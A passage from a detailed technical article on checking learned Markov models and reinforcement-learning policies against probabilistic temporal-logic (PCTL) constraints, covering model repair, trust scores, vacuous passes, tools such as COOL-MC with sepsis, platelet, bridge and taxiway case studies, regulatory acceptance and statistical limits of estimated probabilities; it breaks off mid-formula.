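3. The developer extracts the model, which means getting its states and probabilities into a form that a model checker can read.
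4. The model checker tests each formula.
5. If the model passes, the developer gives it to the controller as a "trusted model".
6. If the model fails, the developer changes the model, the data or the reward function and checks again.
7. If no permitted change is enough, the system sends a notice that the model is not trusted.

Extraction takes no effort for a Markov chain learned by counting, because the table of probabilities is the model, but it can take most of the effort for a neural network.

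After a repair, the checker has to test every formula again, including those the model passed before. One published repair of the lane-change chain raises the probability of slowing down from 0.1817 to about 0.8, which would break any constraint that limits it to 0.2. In the patent's main claim, the developer also retrains the model after every modification. Retraining by maximum likelihood on the same traces would undo a repair made directly to the transition probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2018 paper by releasing the repaired model itself once it passes.

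The notice in step 7 means only that the search found no acceptable model among the permitted changes. In the 2016 paper, Ghosh and colleagues report that no choice of the repair numbers p and q makes the lane-change chain satisfy P<0.1 [F reducedSpeed]. However, their polynomial seems to allow one. With p = 0 and q = −0.09 it gives 0.0935, and every probability in the reconstructed table stays between 0 and 1. Perhaps the solver searched only positive values.

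Repeating the loop also gives an unacceptable model several chances to pass. Suppose the developer collects fresh traces after each failure, and estimation error gives an unacceptable model a 20% chance of passing each time. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 89%. A final check on a model estimated from traces that no earlier attempt used would reduce this risk, provided the developer doesn't repeat it until it succeeds.

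### Checking after training or constraining the training

The SRI researchers train the model without the constraint, then check whether it satisfies the constraint. The alternative is to include the constraint in training, so that the algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy it. One such method, constrained policy optimisation, limits the expected total of an extra cost. If the cost is 1 the first time the car collides and 0 otherwise, its expected total equals the probability of a collision, so the method can handle P≤0.001 [F collision]. The method has no direct way to express a nested formula, such as one that requires quick recovery from every fault.

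Constrained training can save a developer from completing a full training run and then rejecting the result when a slightly different policy would have passed. But training algorithms usually estimate the constrained quantity from sampled runs and meet the limit only approximately, so the finished model still needs checking. A separate check also works with any training method, and a customer or regulator can repeat it without the training code.

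Some methods run the model checker while they are still adjusting the model. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) presents an algorithm for systems that a human and a machine control together. The algorithm adjusts a Markov chain in small steps, checks it along the way, and stops once the chain satisfies all its specifications.

### What exactly has passed?

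A model can pass or fail the same constraint depending on what the engineer chooses to check. The constraint P≤0.2 [F reducedSpeed] gives these results for the lane-change controller:

| What the engineer checks | Probability of slowing down | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learned chain, starting in S0 | 0.1817 | Pass |
| Learned chain, starting in S2 | 0.22 | Fail |
| Policy "always left", starting in S0 | 0.11 | Pass |
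| Policy "always right", starting in S0 | 0.22 | Fail |
| Worst case over all policies, starting in S0 | 1 | Fail |

Checking the constraint from S0 is enough if the controller always takes over as the car comes up behind the truck. If a driver can also hand over control halfway through a move to the right lane, the constraint has to hold from S2 as well.

Whether the policy in the 2018 paper counts as safe depends on this choice. A car has to overtake a van, and Ghosh and colleagues compute the best policy for a reward function learned from an expert's driving. They call the policy unsafe because it drives the car into the van from the position directly behind it. But the car starts one position further back, and from there the policy changes lane at once, passes the van and returns to its lane at the end. If every action has its intended effect, the car never reaches the position directly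 behind the van. The policy therefore satisfies a no-collision constraint at the initial state, where the paper's model repair method tests its constraints. It violates the constraint if the position behind the van also counts as a starting state.

Whether to check one policy or the worst case over all policies depends on what the developer is releasing. A finished policy that never chooses "stay" shouldn't fail the check because "stay" would be dangerous. The worst case is the better test if someone may retrain or replace the policy later. If the model contains choices outside the controller, such as whether the truck driver brakes, the checker should hold the car's policy fixed and take the worst case over those choices.

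A probability estimated from data will almost never equal the bound, so it rarely matters whether the bound is strict. It matters more after a repair, because the smallest change that satisfies a constraint brings the probability only just to the bound. To satisfy P>0.8 [F reducedSpeed], the published repair sets p to 0.3609 and q to 0.0601. These values give 0.79992 in the published polynomial, so the repaired model fails the constraint as printed. Rounding to four decimal places would explain the shortfall. A developer can prevent this by aiming the repair at a higher value, such as 0.82, while keeping the acceptance bound at 0.8.

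### When the result is undecided

A yes-or-no verdict is misleading when the data leave the probabilities uncertain. In the lane-change chain, a car in S3 stays there at each step with probability 0.1, but few traces visit S3. Suppose the traces show only that this probability lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The probability of changing lane or slowing within three steps then lies between 0.984 and 0.998. The constraint requires more than 0.99, so the checker should report "undecided". If more data narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.3, the result would be at least 0.993 and the chain would pass.

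Verification researchers already use a third verdict for other reasons. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists three possible outcomes of a formal check: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. *Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) uses a three-valued logic for models without probabilities. Its method checks a simplified version of a large model and adds detail if the simplified version has too little to decide the result.

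A "fail" result means the model needs repair, while "undecided" means the developer needs more data or a more detailed model. The model should not be released in either case. If "undecided" counted as a pass, a developer could make a model more likely to pass by collecting less data.

### Trust scores

The patent also allows a less strict rule, under which a developer can release a model if its trust score is above a threshold. SRI International describes two such scores.

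One score is based on the probability that the model will satisfy a constraint within a set risk tolerance. The patent gives no formula for it, and its description has at least two possible meanings. The score could be the probability that the temporal logic formula limits, which is 0.9983 for a lane-change car reacting within three steps. It could also be the developer's confidence, given limited data, that the true probability is above 0.99. With few traces, that confidence might be only 0.6, so a report that gives such a score has to specify which probability it is.

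The other score is the percentage of constraints that the model satisfies. Suppose a car has ten constraints and fails only "no collision". It scores 90, and so does a car that fails only a limit on how sharply it brakes. With a trust threshold of 85, the developer could release both. Adding ten constraints that the first car easily meets would raise its score to 95 without making it safer. The score also doesn't reflect the size of a failure, so a collision probability just over the limit lowers the score by the same ten points as a probability of 0.5.

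Raising the threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. Under the patent's claims, a model passes if its score is above the threshold and fails if it is below, but the claims don't cover ties. Ties are unlikely when the score is a probability but common when it is a percentage. With a threshold of 90, the car that fails only "no collision" scores exactly 90, so it neither passes nor fails. With a threshold of 100, no model can pass, because no score exceeds 100. A threshold of 95 does require a model to satisfy all ten constraints, but if the list grows to 30, a model that fails one of them scores 96.7 and passes.

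A safer rule is to accept only models that satisfy every critical constraint, and to use the percentage only to compare those models. The patent's display can show the operator which constraints the model satisfied, which is more useful than the percentage.

SRI also proposes adjusting the score for acceptable violations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit while legally passing a slow vehicle. The developer can instead write the exception into the constraint and keep a pass-or-fail verdict. For example, P≥0.999 [G (speeding → overtaking)] requires that, with probability at least 0.999, the car speeds only while overtaking.

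### Empty passes

A pass is empty if the model would have passed whether or not the system behaves as the constraint is meant to require. This usually happens because the situation that the requirement covers never arises in the model, which is an extreme form of the vacuous satisfaction that Mavridou and colleagues warn of. If no run reaches a state labelled "request", the formula P≥1 [G (request → P≥0.99 [F response])] is true even if the system can't respond to anything.

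Learned models are prone to passing checks trivially because maximum likelihood assigns probability 0 to every transition missing from the data. The lane-change chain has no state labelled "collision", so it satisfies any upper limit on the probability of a collision. Passing a "no collision" check may therefore mean only that none of the recorded cars crashed.

The unbounded lane-change constraint is empty in another way, because it passes due to the shape of the graph. The data can change the result only by leaving out a move. In the patent's sample data, cars leave S3 in only one kind of trace, which goes from S0 to S3 and then to S4, where the car slows down. Without any such trace, cars in the model could never leave S3. If the other probabilities stayed the same, about 3.5% of cars would end up there, and the constraint would fail at 0.965. A single such trace raises the result to exactly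 1, however many other traces show cars staying in S3.

Model repair in its original form cannot reverse this pass, because it changes only transition probabilities and keeps the graph as it is, as *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) explains.

An engineer can detect empty passes with a few extra checks. The query P=? [F request] returns the probability that a request ever occurs, and a result of 0 means the requirement was never tested. For a danger such as a collision, a result of 0 may be correct, but the engineer should find out whether the design rules out the danger or the data contain no examples of it.

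Another check replaces part of the formula with something impossible. If the request formula still holds after "response" is replaced with "false", the system's responses had no effect on the verdict. This check wouldn't expose the problem with the lane-change constraint, because that constraint fails once its target becomes impossible. To expose that problem, the engineer has to make the controller in the model much worse, as in the earlier variant where cars linger in S3, and see whether the constraint still passes.

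### Why not accept a model by its average reward?

Developers often choose between policies by average reward or benchmark score, which can hide rare disasters, as can a limit on expected cost. Suppose a careful policy earns 90 on every run and never crashes, while a hasty policy earns 100 on 499 runs out of 500 and crashes on the other, for a reward of −4,900. Both average 90, but only the careful policy satisfies the constraint P≤0.001 [F collision], because the hasty one crashes with probability 0.002. According to *Model Repair Revamped*, a limit of one in a thousand on the probability of reaching a bad state is typical of such specifications.

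The hasty policy may score higher than the careful one on a benchmark. In a test of 200 runs, it has a 67% chance of never crashing, in which case it scores 100 and the careful policy scores 90.

A larger penalty for crashing would lower the hasty policy's average, but enough reward from other runs could still make up for the crashes. If the policy became faster and earned 110 on a normal run, it could crash about twice as often and still average 90. A probability bound sets a limit on risk that stays the same however much reward the policy earns.

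Reward is still useful, because constraints alone can favour a system that does nothing. For example, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies every limit on collisions. A developer can guard against this by adding a constraint on reaching the destination, or by using the constraints to decide which policies are acceptable and the average reward to choose among them.

### Do standards and regulators accept such evidence?

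Standards bodies and aviation regulators recognise formal checking as one kind of evidence about learned components, but they have given little guidance on which checks are enough. The ISO/IEC standard provides a method for using formal checks to assess the robustness of neural networks. Much of it concerns how a network's output changes when its input changes, which PCTL cannot express. Its closest equivalent to a PCTL constraint is reachability, which concerns whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in a given environment, but the definition does not include probability. The standard covers model checking as a method, and the summary of a draft ISO/IEC specification on verifying AI systems, DTS 42119-3, lists it among the ways to prove that a system has a property.

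In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report on using formal methods to assess machine learning. It concluded that formal methods can help meet some of EASA's certification objectives, including robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The partners demonstrated the methods on a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. The network is meant for maintenance on the ground, so it is quite different from a controller that chooses actions in flight. The report recommended no specific methods or tools, and it found that the tools need further development before they can handle large models.

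EASA is still developing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation, which AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage process. EASA presents the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Separately, EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12, 2026 on a new version of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, a common way to train policies that can be checked against PCTL formulas.

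A PCTL result would be only part of what EASA expects. In a 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, the agency asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and controls on data quality. Similarly, NASA (2024) lists formal specification and checking of properties among other kinds of verification evidence for learned components.

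Aviation rules already limit the failures per hour allowed in a safety-critical system, as SRI's patent points out, so a regulator could supply the number for a PCTL bound. The method of showing that a learned component meets that bound is less settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for developers but no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for achieving them. A developer who submits a PCTL result would therefore have to persuade the regulator that the formula captures the requirement and that the model represents the real system.

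## How is a neural-network policy tested against PCTL constraints?

To test a neural-network policy, an engineer records the network's action in every state the policy can reach, then gives the resulting Markov chain to a model checker. The model checker checks the formulas against a table of transition probabilities, as it would for the lane-change chain, without examining the network's weights. This works if the engineer can describe the environment as an MDP. If the network only interprets camera images and a separate controller chooses the actions, the engineer can instead use the network's measured error rates as transition probabilities.

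### Building the induced chain

Gross and three co-authors introduced the tool COOL-MC in 2022 to connect trained policies with the model checker Storm. It builds the induced chain in these steps:

1. Start in the initial state of the MDP.
2. Attach the labels that are true in this state.
3. Give the state's features to the network and read off the chosen action.
4. Find every state that can follow this action in the MDP, and add these transitions with their probabilities.
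5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new state until no new state appears.
6. Give the chain and the formula to Storm.

In the lane-change MDP, the actions available in S0 are "left", "right" and "stay". If the network picks "left", the tool adds S1 to the chain and ignores S2, so what the network would do in S2 doesn't affect the result. From S1 the tool finds S3, S4 and S5, and then the search ends. The chain has five of the seven states, and the probability of slowing down is 0.11.

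The tool also stops at any state where the formula is already decided, so the same policy can produce chains of different sizes for different formulas. An engineer with several constraints may have to build several chains.

The size of the network hardly matters, because the tool evaluates the network once per state, and any two networks that choose the same actions yield the same chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) likewise claims that its version of the method can verify a network of any size.

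The number of states matters much more. The method can succeed when the full MDP is too large, because the full MDP contains the consequences of every action in every state, and a trained policy never encounters most of them. In the platelet study, Gross built a full MDP with 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions, while the chain for the stockout formula had 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions.

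The engineer must know the dynamics of the environment, because step 4 needs every possible next state and its probability. A simulator that returns one random next state is not enough. The policy must also have no memory, because COOL-MC queries it for one action per state, and a network with memory may act differently in the same state depending on what came before. An engineer can work around this by adding the relevant history to the state, but this increases the number of states. Finally, the policy must reach only finitely many states, so the engineer has to divide speeds, distances and doses into ranges.

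COOL-MC's basic version treats the policy as choosing one fixed action in each state. Many training algorithms produce a probability for each action instead, and a developer may let the released policy choose at random. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, gives the rule for such policies, which averages over the actions:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(α | s) · P(s, α, s′)

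Here π(α | s) is the probability that the policy picks action α in state s. For example, a lane-change policy might pick "left" with probability 0.9 and "stay" with probability 0.1. If the car slows down with probability 0.11 after "left" and 1 after "stay", its overall probability of slowing down is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.199. A check that keeps only the most likely action would give 0.11, so it would wrongly pass this policy under the constraint P≤0.15 [F reducedSpeed]. But the accurate check can lose the reduction in model size, because if the network gives every action a nonzero probability, the chain includes every state that any sequence of actions can reach.

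A network may also choose an unavailable action, such as a repair that exceeds the remaining budget. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The verdict applies to the network together with this rule, so the released system has to use the same rule.

### The sepsis study

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The MDP is ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers derived from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Nearly all of its 717 states represent a group of patients in similar condition, described by the group's average values for 47 features such as blood pressure and blood chemistry. Each run begins in an artificial state, then moves to a starting condition drawn at the frequencies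 found in the data.

Each of the 25 actions combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A run ends in survival or death, judged at 90 days.

Because this MDP is small, Gross could first check it in full and find the limits for any policy:

| Path formula | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
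| F survived | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| ¬highSOFA U survived | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| F (highSOFA ∧ highLactate) | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| F highSOFA | 0.4428 | |
| F lowPressure | 0.5274 | |
| F (highSOFA ∧ lowPressure) | 0.1865 | |
| ¬highSOFA U died | 0.0504 | |
| ¬lowPressure U died | 0.0532 | |

SOFA is a score for organ dysfunction. The label "highSOFA" marks states in the top quarter of SOFA scores, "highLactate" marks the top quarter for blood lactate, and "lowPressure" marks the bottom quarter for mean blood pressure. Treatment matters a good deal in this model, since survival in the first row differs by 24 percentage points between the worst and the best policy.

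The other rows are easy to misread because each number may come from a different policy. Gross describes 0.0504 as the share of patients who die without severe organ dysfunction under the most favourable policy, but a policy could also lower that share by making patients sicker before they die. The policy that best avoids high SOFA scores isn't ideal either. It keeps 55.7% of patients below the threshold, but at most 46.7% can survive without reaching it under any policy. If every run ends in survival or death, at least 9% of patients under this policy die without ever having a high score, nearly twice the 5.04% minimum.

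Gross then trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons. In the first stage, the network learned to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had calculated. In the second, it practised on 25,000 simulated patients with a shield, a program that replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. Checking the induced chain of the finished policy gave these results:

| Path formula | Meaning | Probability |
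|---|---|---|
| F survived | The patient survives | 0.8751 |
| F died | The patient dies | 0.1249 |
| noTreatment U survived | The patient survives without any fluid or vasopressor | 0.2159 |
| F maxFluidOnly | The policy at some point gives the maximum fluid dose and no vasopressor | 0.5414 |
| F maxBoth | The policy at some point gives the maximum dose of both | 0.1029 |
| F pastDoseTop | The patient reaches a state where the past fluid dose is the most important input | 1.0 |

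The last four formulas use labels for the policy's behaviour. COOL-MC attaches these labels while it builds the chain, so PCTL queries can cover what the policy does as well as what happens to the patient.

The policy matches the best attainable survival probability to four decimal places. This result is less impressive because the network had learned from the optimal policy and the shield had corrected its mistakes during practice. The same training would be impossible for an MDP too large to solve, so Gross suggests training on a smaller MDP and checking the policy on the larger one.

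Here the induced chain has all 717 states of the full MDP, because a patient can reach any of them by chance. It has fewer transitions, 35,045 compared with 112,821.

### What does a passed formula leave open?

A hospital that required P≥0.87 [F survived] would accept this policy, and no other policy could do better in the model. But Gross found that its decisions depend mainly on one input, the total fluid dose over the previous four hours.

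He measured the importance of each input in two ways. He disconnected each input from the network in turn, rebuilt the chain and recalculated the survival probability, which fell most when he removed the past dose. He also shuffled the values of one input at a time among the states and recorded how often the chosen action changed. The past dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, largely regardless of the patient's condition.

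A PCTL formula cannot detect this, because its result depends on which action the policy takes in each state, not on the inputs that led to the action. Two networks that choose the same actions in all 717 states induce the same chain, so every formula about treatment and survival gives the same result for both, even if they would disagree about every patient outside the model.

Hardly any real patient has exactly the average values of a group, so nearly all real patients fall outside the model. In the model, the past dose is a good clue to the patient's condition because each state has one fixed value for both. In a hospital, two patients in the same condition may have received different doses of fluid, perhaps because one waited longer for treatment. A policy that relies on the past dose would treat them differently.

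The hospital could avoid the problem by first assigning each patient to the nearest group, but then it could use a table with one action per group instead of a network. Gross cites the potential to generalise to unseen patients as a reason for training a network, and the check doesn't cover that generalisation.

The evidence about the past dose also has weaknesses. Many of the 47 inputs are closely related, so removing one may have little effect because others carry the same information. Low scores for individual measures of the patient's condition therefore don't prove that the network ignores the patient's condition. The last formula in the table also adds little, because if 93.4% of states have a label, a run will almost certainly reach one of them. The probability that every state in the run has the label would be more informative.

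The survival probability is also an average over all admissions, because Storm calculates it from the artificial first state. The trained policy attains the maximum, so it maximizes the survival probability for each starting condition. With a slightly worse policy, the average could still be high while one group of patients did badly, just as a weekly average can be acceptable despite a risky day at the blood bank. The hospital would then need a separate constraint for each group.

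Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use the results of a check to identify which neurons and inputs matter most in the states relevant to a safety formula. They collect these states and record which neurons tend to be active together in them. This can help an engineer find a weakness, but it doesn't determine whether the policy satisfies the formula.

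### Platelets, bridges and taxis

The trained policies in Gross's other two case studies fall short of the optimum. The platelet policy had a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps, which met its 5% limit. The 200 steps cover 100 days, because the model uses one step for each day's order and one for its demand. The best possible policy has a stockout probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so the trained policy's probability is roughly 90 million times the minimum.

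The comparison is somewhat unfair because the policy that minimises stockouts is chosen without regard to waste. Gross also gives a minimum probability of 0 for a completely full store, compared with 0.0105 under the trained policy. He calculated the two minima separately, so one policy may not be able to attain both.

A bounded until formula gave the most practical result of that study. The probability that stock stays at five units or more until it runs out is 0.015. About half of all stockouts therefore happen without a period of low stock to warn the staff.

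The bridge study models three bridges that share a maintenance budget over 20 years. Each bridge has a rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and every year the policy chooses doing nothing, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. Gross invented most of the transition probabilities, so the results show what the method can do but are not a guide to real bridges.

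| Path formula | Probability | States in the chain | Transitions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F failed | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51.1 |
| F critical | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 100,444 | 20.1 |
| F poor | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 31,494 | 6.5 |
| F budgetEmpty | 0.0000012 | 27,033 | 216,187 | 56.6 |

The chain for "poor" is the smallest because the tool stops following a run as soon as any bridge is in poor condition. The lowest attainable value is 0 in all four rows. Gross calls the failure probability "slightly above" this minimum, which seems to understate it, since a bridge fails in one run out of 28 under this policy.

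Gross also altered the input for the current year so that the network always acted as if it were in the last four years of the plan. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. The policy evidently cuts back on maintenance towards the end, because a bridge neglected then is likely to fail only after the 20 years are over, when failure no longer reduces the reward. The formula F failed misses these later failures too, because the model also ends after 20 years. An engineer could add a limit on the probability that a bridge is in poor condition in the final year.

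Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, checked networks that nobody had trained. Two language models wrote the weights of small networks directly as numbers, and Storm checked the resulting policies. The MDPs had between 17 and 16,496 states. In one of them, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

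P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ lowFuel) U twoJobsDone]

All six attempts produced a network that satisfies this formula. In one attempt, a correction step raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the network on its first try. In a related task, networks that chose an optimal action in only 39% of states still completed both jobs with probability 1.

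Accuracy was misleading in both directions because it weights every state equally. One wrong action in a state that every run visits can make every run fail, while errors in states the policy never reaches are harmless.

Those unreached states can matter when the task changes. Gross took six networks that always completed two jobs and checked them, unaltered, on a version of the task with three jobs. Four always completed the third job and two never did. The original check could not have found this difference, because the chain for two jobs ends when the second is done.

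### How large a system can the method handle?

Storm could solve the full MDP in all of these studies, which is how Gross knows the optimal values. The studies show how much smaller an induced chain can be, but none includes a case where only the chain could be checked.

Fixing the policy stops the model from growing with the number of possible actions, but it still grows with the number of random outcomes. With ten bridges instead of three, the number of joint actions would rise from 64 to about a million, and the policy would still choose only one in each state. But if each bridge either keeps its rating or loses a point every year, the number of possible outcomes in a year would rise from 8 to 1,024, and the chain would soon become too large as well.

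The number of states is also a poor predictor of running time. When Gross altered another input, the year within the budget cycle, chains of 18,218 to 27,210 states took 30 to 42 minutes instead of about one minute.

### Replacing a perception network with its error rates

Building an induced chain is infeasible when the network's input is a camera image. A small colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, and nobody can list every image that might follow an action with its probability. Researchers therefore leave the images out of the model.

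*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses PCTL constraints to test an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle from each camera image. A controller uses these estimates to steer, which changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next image.

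The researchers divided positions and headings into a few ranges and ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the true values. They then counted how often it gave each answer. For heading, the counts give these probabilities:

| True heading range | Images | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
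| 2 | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

These probabilities take the place of both the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true heading, the controller reacts to the estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft's movement gives the next true position. The result is a Markov chain, which the researchers checked with PRISM. They used two queries from their industrial partner:

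P=? [F offTaxiway]
P=? [F turnedTooFar]

The first label means that the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centre line, and the second means that its heading is off by more than 35 degrees. The size of the chain depends on the number of ranges, not on the network or the camera, so the approach suits networks far too large to analyse directly. It also uses counts that developers routinely collect.

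Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard that tests each image before the controller uses the estimate. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. In their data 82.1% of images passed, and the model with the guard uses error rates from only those images. An engineer who adds such a guard should also limit the probability of stopping, since a system that rejects every image would stay on the taxiway simply by stopping.

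A chain learned by counting assigns probability 0 to any error missing from the data. The network never mistook heading range 1 for range 2 in 2,101 images, but the true rate of this error could still be around 0.1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the result of a formula.

A more serious problem is that the chain draws the error at each step independently, but glare that confuses the network in one image will probably confuse it in the next. For the guard, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%, if failures are independent. If whatever spoils the first image persists through the next two, the probability could be as high as 17.9%.

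Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, addressed one cause of such repeated errors. They found that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both gives an error rate of about 27%, and therefore a 2.1% probability of three errors in a row. But if half of all journeys are bright throughout and half are dark throughout, the true probability averages 4.9% across all journeys and is 9.8% on a dark taxiway.

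Watson and colleagues build a separate chain for each lighting condition and join them in sequence. For each stretch of the journey, they calculate the probability of an error from every starting state and the probability of ending in each of the other states. To find the error probability for two stretches, they add the first stretch's error probability to the second's, weighting the second by the probability that the first leaves the aircraft in each state. They also derive a limit on the error probability that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches, since the order isn't known in advance.

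The method needs an expert to list the conditions, and it needs a set of images for each one. If the expert doesn't list fog, the analysis leaves it out. Within one condition, the chain still draws each error independently, so a stretch of worn paint that misleads the network in ten consecutive images would need its own condition.

Other researchers have focused on the error rates. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build models in which each transition has a range of probabilities, and aim to prove that the model is no safer than the real system. They tested the approach on automatic braking in a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 as the perception network. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) similarly requires the range calculated from the model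 to contain the real system's probability. No finite set of recorded runs can make this certain, so the paper's goal is a statistical guarantee.

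## How far does a verdict on the model hold for the real system?

A model checker's result is exact for the model but can be wrong about the real system. The developer may have had too little data to estimate the transition probabilities, the model's states may leave out something that affects what happens next, or the world may have changed since the developer gathered the data. More data of the same kind helps only with the first problem. If the states are incomplete, more data brings the model closer to a wrong answer, and if the world has changed, more old data makes an outdated answer look more precise.

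### Estimating probabilities from counts

As in the lane-change chain, developers usually estimate a transition probability as k/n, where n is the number of recorded steps out of a state and k is the number of those that lead to a particular next state. For example, in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a household agent turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 recorded steps from the state "in the kitchen with the stove off", so the estimated probability is 16.8%.

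The 95% confidence interval for this probability runs from about 12% to 23%. At 16.8%, the model would satisfy a constraint that allowed the agent to turn on the stove in at most 20% of such steps, but the data are also consistent with 23%, which would violate it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of independent samples for any accuracy:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of a larger one. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, and halving the error takes four times as many. The formula allows for the hardest case, a probability near one half. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharper formula that accounts for the observed frequency. At a frequency of 16.8%, this formula requires about 10,700 samples.

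A model usually contains many estimated probabilities. If 20 independent estimates each have a 95% interval, the chance that all 20 contain their true values is only about 36%. To be 95% sure of all 20, the developer needs about 99.75% confidence in each, which widens the stove's interval to 10–27%.

Large models can therefore be built from little data. The sepsis benchmark has 17,925 combinations of state and action but only roughly 17,000 patient records. Each record can contribute several treatment steps, but the average combination still has few observations. Gross contrasts the exact probabilities from model checking with estimates of a policy's value taken directly from patient records, which have statistical variance. But the benchmark's transition probabilities also come from patient records, so the model-checking result still carries their variance, which the check doesn't report.

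Choosing the best policy on such a model also tends to give too optimistic a result, because it favours actions that did well by luck. Suppose 25 treatments all have a true survival rate of 80%, and the data contain ten patients for each. The chance that at least one treatment has ten survivors out of ten is 94%. A program that picks the treatment with the highest survival rate in the data would then report a rate of 100%.

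### Transitions missing from the data

Counting gives unseen transitions a probability of 0, which can hide a real danger. If none of 184 steps from a state led to a collision, the true probability could still be as high as 1.6% per step, at 95% confidence.

Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 whole runs fail takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without failing. A system with a rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of passing the test.

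A single missing transition can greatly change a result. Bazille and colleagues give the example of a state that leads to each of two end states with the same small probability and otherwise loops back to itself. The system reaches each end state with probability 1/2. If one of the two transitions never occurs in the data, the probability of reaching that end state is 0 in the learned chain.

Laplace smoothing avoids these zeros by adding a small number α to the count of every possible transition:

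(k + α) / (n + mα)

Here m is the number of possible next states. Suppose the 184 steps have three possible next states, with counts of 31, 153 and 0. With α = 1, the first estimate rises from 16.8% to 17.1%, and the unseen transition gets a probability of 0.53%.

The choice of α can decide the verdict. With α = 0.1, the unseen transition gets a probability of 0.05%. If it leads to a collision and the system takes 100 steps from this state, the same data give a collision probability of about 41% with α = 1 and about 5% with α = 0.1. Smoothing also requires the developer to know which transitions are possible, since adding α to an impossible one gives the model a danger that the real system doesn't have.

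### How small errors grow

A small error in a transition probability can grow into a large error in the result if the system stays in the same state for many steps. Imagine a robot that is looking for its charger. At each step it breaks down with probability 0.001, finds the charger with probability 0.009, and otherwise keeps looking. The probability that it eventually breaks down is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.009) = 0.10

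If the true probability of a breakdown is 0.002 per step, the probability that the robot eventually breaks down is 0.002 / 0.011, or about 0.18. The model would therefore satisfy the constraint P≤0.15 [F broken] while the real robot would violate it, because the model's per-step probability is off by 0.001.

The same error has little effect if the system soon leaves the affected state. In an example from PRISM's course notes, each attempt to send a message succeeds with probability 0.98, fails permanently with probability 0.01, and leads to another attempt with probability 0.01. The message eventually arrives with probability 98/99. If the true probability of permanent failure per attempt is 0.011 and that of another attempt is 0.009, the probability of eventual failure rises only from 1.01% to 1.11%.

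Bazille and colleagues prove a limit on this growth for two chains with the same possible transitions. For each state, add up the differences between the two chains' probabilities of leaving it for each next state, and let η be the largest total. Let c be the lowest probability of settling the outcome within ℓ steps, from any state where it is still open. The two chains' probabilities of reaching the target then differ by less than

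ℓ × η / c

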